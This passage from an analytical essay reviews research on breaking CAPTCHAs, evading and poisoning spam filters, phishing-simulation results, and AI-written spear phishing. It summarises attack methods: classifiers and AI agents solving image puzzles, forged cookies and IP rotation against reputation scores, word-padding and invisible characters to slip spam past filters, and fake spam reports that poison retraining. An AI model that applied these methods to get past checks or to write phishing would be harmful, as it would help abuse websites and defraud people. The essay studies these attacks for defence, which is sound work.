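### Pictures and sound

Designers had already begun looking for something harder than text. Asirra asked people to tell cats from dogs, and researchers broke it within a year of its release. MintEye asked them to straighten a distorted picture, and a program of 23 lines solved it. Two teams broke NuCaptcha, which put moving text in a video.

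Google launched a new reCAPTCHA in December 2014, according to *I'm Not a Human* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016), the slides for a security-conference talk. Many visitors only had to tick a box. Others saw nine pictures and had to choose those that matched a sample, such as all the pictures of wine. *I Am Robot*, by the same researchers, describes a program that solved 70.8% of these puzzles, in 19 seconds each. It sent the pictures to image-labelling services and Google's reverse image search, none of which were built to break CAPTCHAs, then looked for labels that several pictures shared. Google made the puzzles harder after the researchers reported their results.

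*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported a success rate of 100%, against 68–71% in earlier work. The researchers trained an image classifier on about 14,000 labelled pictures covering the 13 kinds of object that the puzzles asked for, such as buses and crosswalks. The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 70.8% in the 2016 study is the share of individual puzzles solved, while 100% means that the bot eventually got through. In the first tests, the bot was given an average of about 19 puzzles per pass. But people often have to solve several puzzles too, and the researchers found no significant difference between the number that people and bots needed.

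By 2026, attackers no longer had to train their own models. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used two free image models on an ordinary laptop. The first compared each tile with two captions, such as "a photo of a fire hydrant" and "a photo of something else", and selected the tile if the first caption fit sufficiently better. It solved 58% of the puzzles made of separate pictures. The second located objects within a single picture divided into 16 squares and solved 43.5% of those puzzles. The complete system got through in 92.6% of 500 sessions on real websites. The repetition formula roughly predicts this difference, since with about a 53% chance per puzzle, three or four independent tries would be enough to reach that rate.

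Sivakorn and Gottlieb also passed reCAPTCHA by giving an AI assistant instructions in plain English instead of writing a program. For newer kinds of puzzle, they cite Halligan, an agent that solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types. Halligan ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model several generations behind those of late 2026, so current agents would probably score higher. Attackers once had to write a new program when the type of puzzle changed, but an agent like Halligan can work out what a new puzzle requires from the instructions on the screen.

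Blind users cannot solve picture puzzles, so most services also offer an audio version, and attackers can choose whichever is easier. In 2009, an off-the-shelf speech recognizer solved at most 1% of eBay's audio puzzles, while a program built for the purpose solved over 75%. By 2018, Polakis's *In Deep Trouble* described solvers for audio CAPTCHAs in general that simply used commercial speech-recognition services.

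### From puzzles to reputation

Google now relies less on puzzles. When a visitor ticks reCAPTCHA's box, Google examines the browser, its cookies and its past activity, and shows a puzzle only if the visitor looks suspicious. A later version, reCAPTCHA v3, works invisibly and gives each visitor a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably human). The website decides what score is high enough.

Attackers can also search for ways past this kind of check. *I Am Robot* tested different browser settings and found that a Google tracking cookie only had to be nine days old for the user to get the simple tick-box, even if the browser had never visited another page. The researchers created more than 63,000 such cookies in a day on one machine, and could pass between 52,000 and 60,000 tick-boxes a day from a single internet address. Google changed its risk analysis after they reported this.

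Plesner and colleagues encountered the same system in 2024. Their bot passed 20 times from one internet address without much trouble. On the 21st run, Google kept sending puzzles until the researchers gave up after about 200. This no longer happened when they used a virtual private network to change the address for every run. Google had apparently judged the address suspicious, even though the bot was solving the puzzles as well as before.

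Some real people have no browsing history that Google can recognize, and a site that relied on reputation alone would lock them out. Most sites therefore still fall back on a picture puzzle, and a bot with no history gets the same puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used a fresh browser for every session for this reason, so their 92.6% is the rate at which bots with no history get through. Even a very good reputation score cannot make the whole check much stronger than the puzzle.

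### Hired solvers

An attacker who cannot write a solver can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. In the 2011 study, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at an underground solving service were 89% to 98% accurate on four popular text schemes and 72% to 75% accurate on reCAPTCHA. No program of the time was nearly as accurate. Website owners could not stop these workers by redesigning the puzzles, because any puzzle that stopped them would also have stopped customers.

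Redesigning a CAPTCHA disrupted solving programs more than it disrupted hired people. According to *I Am Robot*, the underground market traditionally preferred people because a CAPTCHA service could change its puzzles quickly and each program worked on only one type. In 2014, *The End is Nigh* still judged that hiring people would cost attackers less than reproducing its solver. Two years later, the *I Am Robot* program matched a popular paid service in accuracy and speed at almost no cost. By then, Google was showing its hardest distorted text to some suspicious visitors, although programs could already read it. *I Am Robot* suggests that the text's real purpose was to slow down hired people.

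Halligan costs 2.4 cents per puzzle and solves 60.7% of them, so each success costs about 4 cents. Anyone who can hire people to solve the puzzles for less has no financial reason to use it. For reCAPTCHA, Sivakorn and Gottlieb avoided that cost by running free models on a laptop.

### How long each scheme lasted

For four schemes, the record gives both an approximate starting date and a date by which researchers had broken them.

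| Scheme | In use from | Broken by | Success rate | Longest possible time to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | After September 2000 | September 2002 | Over 80% | 2 years |
| Yahoo, second version | August 2004 | End of 2004 | 45.7% | 5 months |
| Microsoft, Hotmail | 2002, with arcs by 2004 | Summer 2007 | About 61% (estimated) | 5 years, or about 3 for the arcs |
| reCAPTCHA, picture puzzles | December 2014 | 2016 | 70.8% | 2 years |

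These times are upper bounds, because people who make money from breaking a CAPTCHA have reason to keep it secret, and researchers may delay publishing. Yan and El Ahmad told Microsoft about their attack in September 2007 and, at the company's request, kept it secret until April 2008. In February 2008, observers noticed a surge of spam from Microsoft's email accounts. A security firm examined a bot that was opening these accounts and passing the CAPTCHA 30–35% of the time. The bot sent each puzzle to a remote server, and outsiders didn't know whether a program or people were solving them.

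Looking only at the success rates also misses earlier breaks. By the 1% standard, EZ-Gimpy had already failed when Baird and Chew's program reached 20%, some time before Mori and Malik's result. But a laboratory break shows only that bots could have passed, and attackers may have kept paying people to solve CAPTCHAs because it was easier.

Microsoft kept improving its CAPTCHA during the five years, so no single version lasted that long. Google's text scheme probably did best. Programs solved 4.9% of its puzzles in 2004 and an estimated 8.7% in 2007, but none in the 2011 study. According to that study, the scheme had been in use for more than four years. The figures do not form a trend, because different programs attacked different versions, but they show that a well-chosen redesign could still protect a text CAPTCHA for several years.

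### Targeted search and better vision

Until about 2011, most breaks depended on somebody studying a particular scheme, because general-purpose software was not good enough. Before they turned to Microsoft's CAPTCHA, Yan and El Ahmad had broken several others almost every time just by counting the dark pixels in each letter, although the best commercial text-recognition programs could not read them. The rules that removed Microsoft's arcs would have been useless against a scheme without arcs. Mori and Malik's method is a partial exception, since Malik's group had developed it to recognize objects of all kinds, but they still needed Yahoo's word list and a large supply of practice puzzles.

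Better general tools have mattered more since then. The 2014 solver needed examples of each scheme but no new code, and it worked on redesigns meant to stop earlier attacks. The 2016 attack on reCAPTCHA used existing image-labelling services. The free model that solved 58% of separate-picture puzzles in 2026 had learned from 400 million captioned images and had no training on CAPTCHAs. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used 1,000 labelled puzzles to choose between models and set the threshold for selecting a tile. This was very little search compared with the year that Decaptcha took.

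By a rough estimate, targeted search may have broken audio CAPTCHAs as much as nine years sooner than general-purpose speech recognition would have. A purpose-built program beat eBay's audio CAPTCHA in 2009, when an ordinary speech recognizer was nearly useless, and commercial speech services were good enough by 2018. The gap would be smaller if those services had become good enough before anyone tried them.

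Better image recognition does not help a machine get past a reputation score. People found the published ways around Google's score by trial and error. They tested cookies of different ages until one worked, and changed their IP address before every run.

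## What happens to a spam filter that is not updated

A mail provider can often repair a failing spam filter just by retraining it on recent mail, whereas a website whose CAPTCHA fails has to find a new puzzle. Researchers can also run an old filter and a newer one on the same messages to measure how much the updates helped.

### How a filter scores a message

Graham's filter of 2002 gives each word a spam probability,

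p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G),

where the word occurs b times in a pile of B spam messages and g times in a pile of G legitimate ones. The 2 protects words that turn up in real mail, because Graham thought that losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. The filter keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99.

The filter then combines the words as if each were independent evidence. A word with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and multiplying the odds of all the words gives the odds that the message is spam. The filter's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In Graham's own mail, "madam" and "promotion" each had a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, while "describe" and "continuation" each had 0.01, or 1 to 99. Suppose a spam message contains "madam" and "promotion", and its other words are neutral.

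| Innocent words added | Odds of spam | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,801 to 1 | 99.99% | Blocked |
| "describe" | 99 to 1 | 99% | Blocked |
| "describe", "continuation" | 1 to 1 | 50% | Delivered |

Graham also described a real spam message that the filter only just caught, with a score of 0.9027. Adding "describe" would have pushed "valuable" out of the fifteen words used to calculate the score and cut it to about 0.02. Most spam was much more blatant. In a typical message, all fifteen words had a spam probability of 0.99, and a spammer would have needed innocent words in eight of the fifteen places to get past the filter.

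The spammer would also have needed to know which words to use. "Continuation" indicated legitimate mail because Graham corresponded about programming. One spam message got through by luck because it mentioned several programming languages and Morris, the name of a friend. Otherwise the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter, partly because spammers would find it hard to tune a message to thousands of different word lists.

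### Adding innocent words

A spammer who knows nothing about the recipient can still guess which words will help a message past the filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added random words to one short advertisement for anti-spyware software and tested 1,000 versions for each number of added words on two filters. SpamBayes, a free filter of the same general type as Graham's, labeled 984 of the 1,000 versions "unsure" when 50 common English words were added. With 100 common words it accepted 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it accepted them all. Words drawn from a whole dictionary worked less well, and adding 200 of them got only 269 versions accepted. The other filter, CRM114, blocked every version. Since all the versions came from one advertisement, the experiment shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

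Lowd and Meek ran a larger test in 2005, using two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The naive Bayes filter calculates each word's weight separately, much as Graham's does, while the maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, how many test messages were needed to find those words.

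| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Use the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without feedback, the best method was to choose words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because many spammers had already tried them. News articles supplied the best words against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, so a spammer who didn't know which filter was in use could easily choose badly. Words from Usenet discussion groups were safer, and 257 of them would have been enough against either filter.

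With feedback, the spammer can also rank the good words. The spammer takes a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds a known spammy word and a good one. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the spammy one. Ranking takes far more test messages, but Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 reasonable for a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver. If the filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many.

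The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail. But it gave a few words very large weights, and a spammer who found them needed only nine to get past it. A provider that tested both filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the one that was easier to beat by searching for such words.

### Finding the cheapest disguise

Both Hotmail filters are *linear*, meaning they add up the weights of a message's words and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many accept-or-reject answers a spammer needs from a filter to find the disguise that changes the fewest words. In a linear filter, each word adds the same amount to the total regardless of the other words, so the spammer doesn't have to try every combination.

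Their algorithm starts with a legitimate message and makes it more like the spam that the spammer wants to send. It treats each difference between the two as a change to the spam. It undoes any change that the message doesn't need to pass the filter, then looks for two changes that it can replace with one. When it can do neither, the message has at most twice as many changes as the disguise with the fewest. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more to get the message past the filter than the two least useful changes in the current message, so the algorithm would have made that swap.

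In practice the algorithm did better than this guarantee. With a list of 1,000 common words, it typically needed about 10,000 test messages against the maximum entropy filter and 25,000 against naive Bayes. It changed 12 and 34 words respectively, about 11% more than the minimum. However, the search could not start in 28% of runs against maximum entropy and 16% of those against naive Bayes, because changing words in the body of the message was not enough to change the filter's classification.

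A spammer does not have to understand the whole filter to get past it. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a particular word can ever change a linear filter's verdict is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works. Finding a few changes that get a message through is much easier.

### When the filter and the spammer respond to each other

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. In one version, the spammer knows the filter completely, gains 20 points for every spam delivered and loses one point for each added word, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer added words and all 481 afterward.

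In response, for every message that looked legitimate, the filter computed which spam messages the spammer could have disguised to produce it, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. This reduced the misses to 93 without blocking any legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the same defence reduced the misses only from 408 to 164. Lowd and Meek objected that the model assumes a spammer who knows everything about the original filter but doesn't know that it has changed.

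When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became evidence of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. The words then passed as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to them.

Real filters usually respond more simply, by retraining. Lowd and Meek disguised spam by adding up to 100 words from a list of 1,000. Depending on the list, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% or 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 more messages, with the spam disguised in the same kind of way, and gave these messages extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked disguised spam about as well as they had blocked undisguised spam before the attack.

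How well retraining works seems to depend heavily on the choice of training examples. After Wittel and Wu retrained SpamBayes on their original advertisement without the added words, 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still got through. Retraining also has to be fast enough. Lowd and Meek tested a spammer who kept drawing on the same word lists, and they said they could only assume, and hope, that a provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new ones.

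### How frozen filters age

The longest record of a spam filter ageing comes from SpamAssassin, a free filter whose developers write rules that look for signs of spam, such as common misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule adds to a message's score, and the filter normally blocks messages that score above 5. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). They sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them. Weighting the groups by size gives each release's catch rate for the whole collection.

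| Release | All spam | Classic spam (41% of messages) | Type dominant from about 2004 (36%) | Type growing from 2007 (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 30% | 57% | 7% | 18% |
| 2003 | 39% | 79% | 6% | 20% |
| 2004 | 35% | 83% | 2% | 1% |
| 2005 | 44% | 88% | 22% | 2% |
| 2007 | 80% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| 2009 | 87% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The 2002 release of the filter would have let through 93% of the type of spam that became dominant about two years later. Without updates, it would still have caught more than half of classic spam, which made up about 20% of all spam in 2010.

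These rates are probably lower than users experienced. Guerra and colleagues had to switch off the blacklists of known spam senders, because old copies were not always available, but they kept the blocking threshold SpamAssassin uses when the blacklists are on. They also had no legitimate mail to test, so some of the improvement in later releases could have come from stricter rules that also blocked more legitimate mail.

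The January 2007 release of the filter matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The other releases after the first also did best, by this measure, on spam from the year before they came out. These figures compare releases and are not error rates, but they suggest that the rules were already going out of date when users installed them.

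Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers noticed which tricks the filter detected and abandoned them. SpamAssassin would have made that easy because its code is public, so a spammer can run a private copy and see the score of every draft. But developers tend to write a rule when a trick is at its most popular, and many tricks would have faded afterwards anyway. Spam also changes with the news and the seasons. Fawcett (2003), in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, described these changes as a mix of constant, periodic and episodic patterns. Spammers searching for ways past the filter therefore can't explain all of the decline after each release.

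In 2006, Pu and Webb sorted spam tricks into those that became extinct and those that coexisted with the filters that detected them. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, later formally defined these categories and applied them to 169,274 messages collected over five years. Guerra and colleagues compared how often each trick appeared before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and a type of invalid message identifier fell from 23% to 1%. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. Several of the other tricks that survived involved how the sending computer identified itself, and one of these rose from 2% to 9%. They probably survived because changing the computers that send spam takes more work than rewriting a subject line. Graham had guessed in 2002 that the sending computers would be the harder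 part to disguise.

Updating can also remove protection. The 2009 release of SpamAssassin caught none of a fourth group of spam, which made up about 11% of the collection and had been common before 2002. SpamAssassin's developers delete rules that no longer seem useful. By 2010 this kind of spam was becoming slightly more common again, and Guerra and colleagues suggested running old and new filters together.

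A more recent study of text messages, *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that a filter trained on a 2012 collection caught 99% of the spam from that collection but less than 80% of spam from 2018 to 2023. The newer messages came from complaints on social media, so the difference in source may explain part of the drop. A filter trained on both old and new messages caught 99.5% of spam but also blocked 7.5% of legitimate messages.

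Li and colleagues also attacked that newer filter by inserting up to five deletion control characters, which readers don't notice, into each spam message. This got 20% of the messages through, and retraining the filter on examples of the attack reduced that to 4.8%.

### Why email stayed usable

Retraining works only if somebody keeps supplying fresh labels. Graham planned to get them from the delete button, and Hotmail asked volunteers to label some of the mail they received. Every spam that reaches an inbox can then help block the next one, so a spammer who gets a message through to millions of people also gives the filter plenty of examples.

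Spammers can abuse such reports. Li and colleagues added innocent messages containing a company's name to the training data and labelled them as spam. When these fake reports made up 1% of the spam examples, the retrained filter wrongly blocked up to 54% of innocent messages that mentioned the company. Its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so the provider might not have noticed.

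Mail providers also check the sender against blacklists of computers that have sent spam. Adding innocent words to a message doesn't get it past a blacklist, so the spammer needs to send from another computer, which will also be blacklisted if enough people report its mail. Guerra and colleagues describe how spammers moved from sending mail directly to routing it through other people's badly secured servers, and then to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

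The economics of spam help the defenders too. Sending a message is profitable only if

cost per message < share delivered × response rate × profit per response.

Graham put the response rate for spam at no more than 15 per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. If each response brings in $20, an unfiltered message is worth 0.03 cents to the spammer. A filter that lets through 0.5% of spam reduces that to 0.00015 cents, and the spammer has to send about 13 million messages for each response instead of 67,000. A filter that lets through 1% of spam can still ruin the spammer's business because each delivered message is worth so little, whereas the same pass rate can make a CAPTCHA useless.

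Filters also force spammers to weaken their sales pitch. Graham expected future spam to be little more than a friendly greeting and a link, which might get past a filter but would persuade fewer people to buy. He hoped this would eventually make spammers give up.

### Spam written by AI

Many spammers now use AI to write their messages. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes these messages as more formal than human-written spam, with fewer grammatical errors. Attackers also seem to be testing which wordings get past filters and attract more clicks. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a language model could turn a list of innocent words into plausible sentences, making the added words harder to detect. A modern model can also change the wording while keeping the sales pitch intact, so the trade-off Graham was counting on may be weaker now.

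Barracuda, which worked with Columbia Engineering researchers on the study, sells email security. The share of spam written by AI doesn't measure how much of that spam gets through. Columbia Engineering reported that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing and had not changed their overall strategies. Better writing could still help spam get past filters that check the text and make it more convincing to recipients, but it doesn't improve the sending computer's reputation.

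## How often phishing simulations fool employees

A phishing email that gets past the spam filter still has to persuade somebody to act on it. Employers run phishing simulations to estimate how often that would happen, giving each recipient a different link so that they can record who clicks. They also set the spam filter to let the fake emails through, so the results measure only how employees respond to emails that reach them. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, 2026) describes a hospital in Norway whose filter blocked the test email until the email provider made an exception.

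Failing a phishing simulation usually means clicking the link in a fake email. A click can be enough to infect a computer, but an attacker who wants a password also needs the employee to type it in. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, counted both kinds of failure at a large company. Staff clicked on 5.7% of the fake emails and went on to take a "dangerous action", such as entering login details or enabling macros in an attached file, on 4.1%. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found a much wider gap at a large research university, where staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails but entered login details only 3.0% of the time when a campaign asked for them.

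Click rates can overstate or understate how often employees are fooled. Security software sometimes opens a link to check it, which looks like a person clicking. Employees who never open the email count as having resisted it. In the university's campaigns that tracked this, staff opened only about 35% of the emails.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

After excluding temporary staff, shared accounts and people who never logged in, Ho and colleagues had data on 19,789 hospital employees. The hospital had randomly assigned them to a control group and four training groups, each of roughly 3,950. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a lure saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, in a version that was either general or based on the email that had just fooled them. Each group was also divided into four "tracks", which received the lures in different orders. Trained and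 untrained employees therefore received the same lures in the same months, so a run of weak lures could not make the training look effective.

Each employee received eight messages, one a month. All ten lures came from the standard library of the security company Proofpoint. The last column of the table shows how much lower the average click rate of the four trained groups was than that of the control group.

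| Message | Recipients who clicked | Reduction with training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.8% | −0.3 |
| Stolen login details | 1.9% | 2.3 |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% | 2.2 |
| Shared document | 9.0% | 2.8 |
| Shared medical document | 9.2% | 0.8 |
| Document to sign | 9.6% | 1.1 |
| Building evacuation plan | 10.3% | 3.0 |
| Speeding ticket | 18.6% | 2.1 |
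| New dress code | 27.7% | 2.9 |
| New vacation policy | 30.8% | 0.3 |

The typical message fooled about 10% of recipients, and training lowered the rate by 1.7 points on average. Switching from a typical message to the one about vacation, the most successful of the ten, raised the rate by about 21 points, more than 12 times the average effect of training. Training made almost no difference to how often the vacation message worked. An attacker could not have known which message to choose from the subject alone. The emails about benefits and vacation both appeared to come from human resources, but the vacation email drew four times as many clicks.

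### Eight chances to fail

In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked a link in a simulated phishing email, and by the eighth month, 56% had done so at least once. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes this as more employees falling for the emails "as time went on". But the 56% counts everyone who had ever clicked, so it can't fall over time and can rise even if employees stay as careful as they were on the first day.

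The repetition formula gives almost the same figure. If an employee has a 10% chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one failure in eight independent tries is

1 − 0.9^8 = 0.57, or 57%.

The close match is partly luck. Ten percent is roughly the median for the ten messages, but the most effective ones raise the average to 12.7%. At that rate, eight independent tries would fool 66% of employees, or 64% after allowing for those who received fewer than eight messages. The real figure is lower because some people click much more readily than others, so more of the clicks are repeats by the same people.

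| Failures in eight months | Expected if all employees were alike | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 66% | 56% |
| At least two | 27% | 26% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
| At least four | 1.2% | 3.5% |

Lain and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. They sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months, and 32% clicked at least once. If each email had independently had a 5.7% chance of being clicked, the overall click rate, 37% of employees would have clicked at least once. Part of the difference arose because only some employees saw warnings on the emails.

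Hydari and colleagues examined repeat clicking using records of 19,341 university employees and 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. They concluded that lasting differences in how likely people are to click explain most of the repeat clicking. But they also estimated that a click itself raises the chance of another by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, which would be a sizeable effect at the upper end.

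Even so, hundreds of the hospital's employees ignored seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth. An attacker who needs only one victim doesn't need repeated attempts, because at a 10% click rate, sending one message to 22 people gives a 90% chance of at least one click.

### Rating the difficulty of a lure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its Phish Scale to let employers compare simulations that use different emails. Raters count the visible cues that an email is fake, such as spelling mistakes and suspicious links. They also judge how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. The scale combines the count and the judgment into a rating of how hard the email is to spot as fake.

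| Cues | Poor fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

For *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company. They used the NIST Phish Scale to rate how hard the emails were to detect. Click rates were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

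The doubling from easy to hard is further evidence that the choice of lure matters. It is weaker evidence for the scale, because some ratings don't seem to follow it. The company's raters classed two emails about "vulnerabilities" as hard, although they had counted 16 and 18 cues in them and judged the story a poor fit. Both should be easy according to the grid.

Rozema and Davis also point out that an employer can reach a low target click rate, such as 2%, by sending easy emails. UC San Diego Health could have done this by using its password reset message. By contrast, a single email at the Norwegian hospital in Yeng's study drew clicks from 53% of 753 employees. A click rate published without the email that produced it is therefore a poor measure of how careful an organization's staff are.

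### Training and control groups

Older studies of training were more encouraging. In laboratory experiments, people generally recognized phishing better after training and remembered the lessons for at least several days. Kumaraguru et al. and Hillman et al. also saw failure rates fall over successive simulations in real organizations, but Ho et al. note that neither team had a true control group. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password reset in August could see failures fall from 31% to 2% even if employees had learned nothing.

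A baseline measured before training is not enough to isolate the effect of training if later emails use different lures. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 12-month company study with more than 13,000 fake emails, which began with a round before any mandatory training. No participant received the same template twice, so any comparison of a person's results before and after training also compares different lures. Siadati and colleagues tried to correct for such differences statistically at an organization with 19,000 employees, and concluded that training helped people recognize persuasive attacks.

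Laboratory volunteers also pay much more attention. In one experiment they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas more than half of the hospital's training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions. In the groups given interactive training, those who had completed a session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had not. They may have been more careful people, but completing the static page brought no such benefit, so the interactive exercise itself may have taught them something. Employees who had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue for it.

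In the trial by Lain and colleagues, the half of the participants assigned to training clicked more often than the other half (3,593 times compared with 3,087). The training page may have given them a false sense of security. In a follow-up survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. A later trial by Lain and colleagues found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing worked just as well.

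At the financial technology company, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. But the control group had only 462 people, so its click rate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, and the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's. Training seemed to work better against hard emails than easy ones, but that comparison relies on the same small control group.

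The design of the training page may matter too. Hydari and colleagues found that some pages largely removed the effect of one click on the next, especially those that explained the emotions and mental shortcuts involved or encouraged employees to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the fake email made the effect slightly worse. Everyone who clicked saw some kind of page, so these results cannot show whether training is better than none.

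Companies that sell training claim larger improvements. Lain and colleagues noted that a joint industry report making such claims gave no results from controlled experiments. The academic trials also used commercial emails and training material, but their control groups let researchers separate the effect of the training from the effect of the lures.

### Warnings and reports

Warnings reduced clicks far more than training did at the company Lain and colleagues studied. Employees who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails, close to the typical rate at UC San Diego Health. Adding a line above the email that said it looked suspicious cut this to about 3.6%, and giving the reasons for suspicion made no significant further difference. But a filter has to flag an email as suspicious before it can add a warning. The company also put these warnings only on its fake emails, so some employees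 may have learned that a warning meant a test.

Employees can also warn the security team. Lain and colleagues estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a company, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and one of them would probably do so within five minutes. That may still be too late, since Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for only 53% of the emails that were both reported and clicked. But each extra recipient might raise the alarm, so testing lures on many employees is risky for the attacker.

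Neither of the longer trials found signs of fatigue. Employees in Lain and colleagues' trial kept reporting emails at a steady rate for 15 months, and the hospital's employees completed repeat training sessions as often as first ones. But both groups received at most about one fake email a month, so they were tested far less often than someone who approves an AI agent's commands one after another.

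### Phishing written by AI

*Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to one person, and until recently somebody had to research each victim by hand. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an AI tool that looked up each target online and wrote a personalized email (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024; published in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*). The 101 participants were in four groups, each sent a different kind of email. In the group sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI alone and 56% for emails by AI with human help.

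A year earlier, in another experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written emails had fooled at most 44% of recipients and the best human-written ones 79%. AI seemed to have caught up by the 2024 study, but the samples were small. If the four groups in that study were of similar size, each had about 25 people and a margin of error of around 20 points. The ordinary emails were also not personalized, so the jump from 12% to 54% does not separate the effect of AI from that of personalization.

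*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) separated the two in a much larger experiment on 7,741 staff at a German university.

| Email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

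For generic emails, it made no clear difference who wrote them. Personal emails did better, and the human author, a senior security researcher who spent seven minutes on each, did more than twice as well as the AI. (Czybik and colleagues give the AI's rate as 10.0%, which is its share of all emails sent.)

But the AI's emails cost only about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the researcher spent almost half an hour per click. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible would choose the AI, even though its emails are less convincing.

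Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalization when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Only people with information about them online could receive a personalized email, while most people who received a generic one had no such information. About 600 people who did have public information received generic emails, and they clicked roughly 6% of the time. Personalization came closer to doubling that rate than tripling it.

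The AI probably also did worse because the university had told staff to expect a phishing exercise and because the researchers used small models that could run on a single graphics card. More capable models might do better, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much. Giving these models more information about the target did not help. People with the longest profiles clicked least, apparently because the AI paraphrased their details into vaguer emails, although these people were also slightly less likely to click on generic emails.

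The university's spam filter would have offered little protection. When the researchers tried it on their emails, it flagged one out of 3,949.

Two other studies asked people for their opinions of AI-written emails instead of recording clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written spear phishing less suspicious than real phishing emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested emails with four levels of workplace detail by asking people whether they would open the link. People answering a survey about phishing are likely to be more alert than employees clearing an inbox, so their answers cannot be treated as click rates.

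Czybik and colleagues cite figures from the security company Barracuda, which links spear phishing to 66% of data breaches although it makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails. Attackers probably save personalized emails for the most valuable targets and put more work into those attacks, so these figures don't measure the effect of personalization alone.

### How little searching the simulations involved

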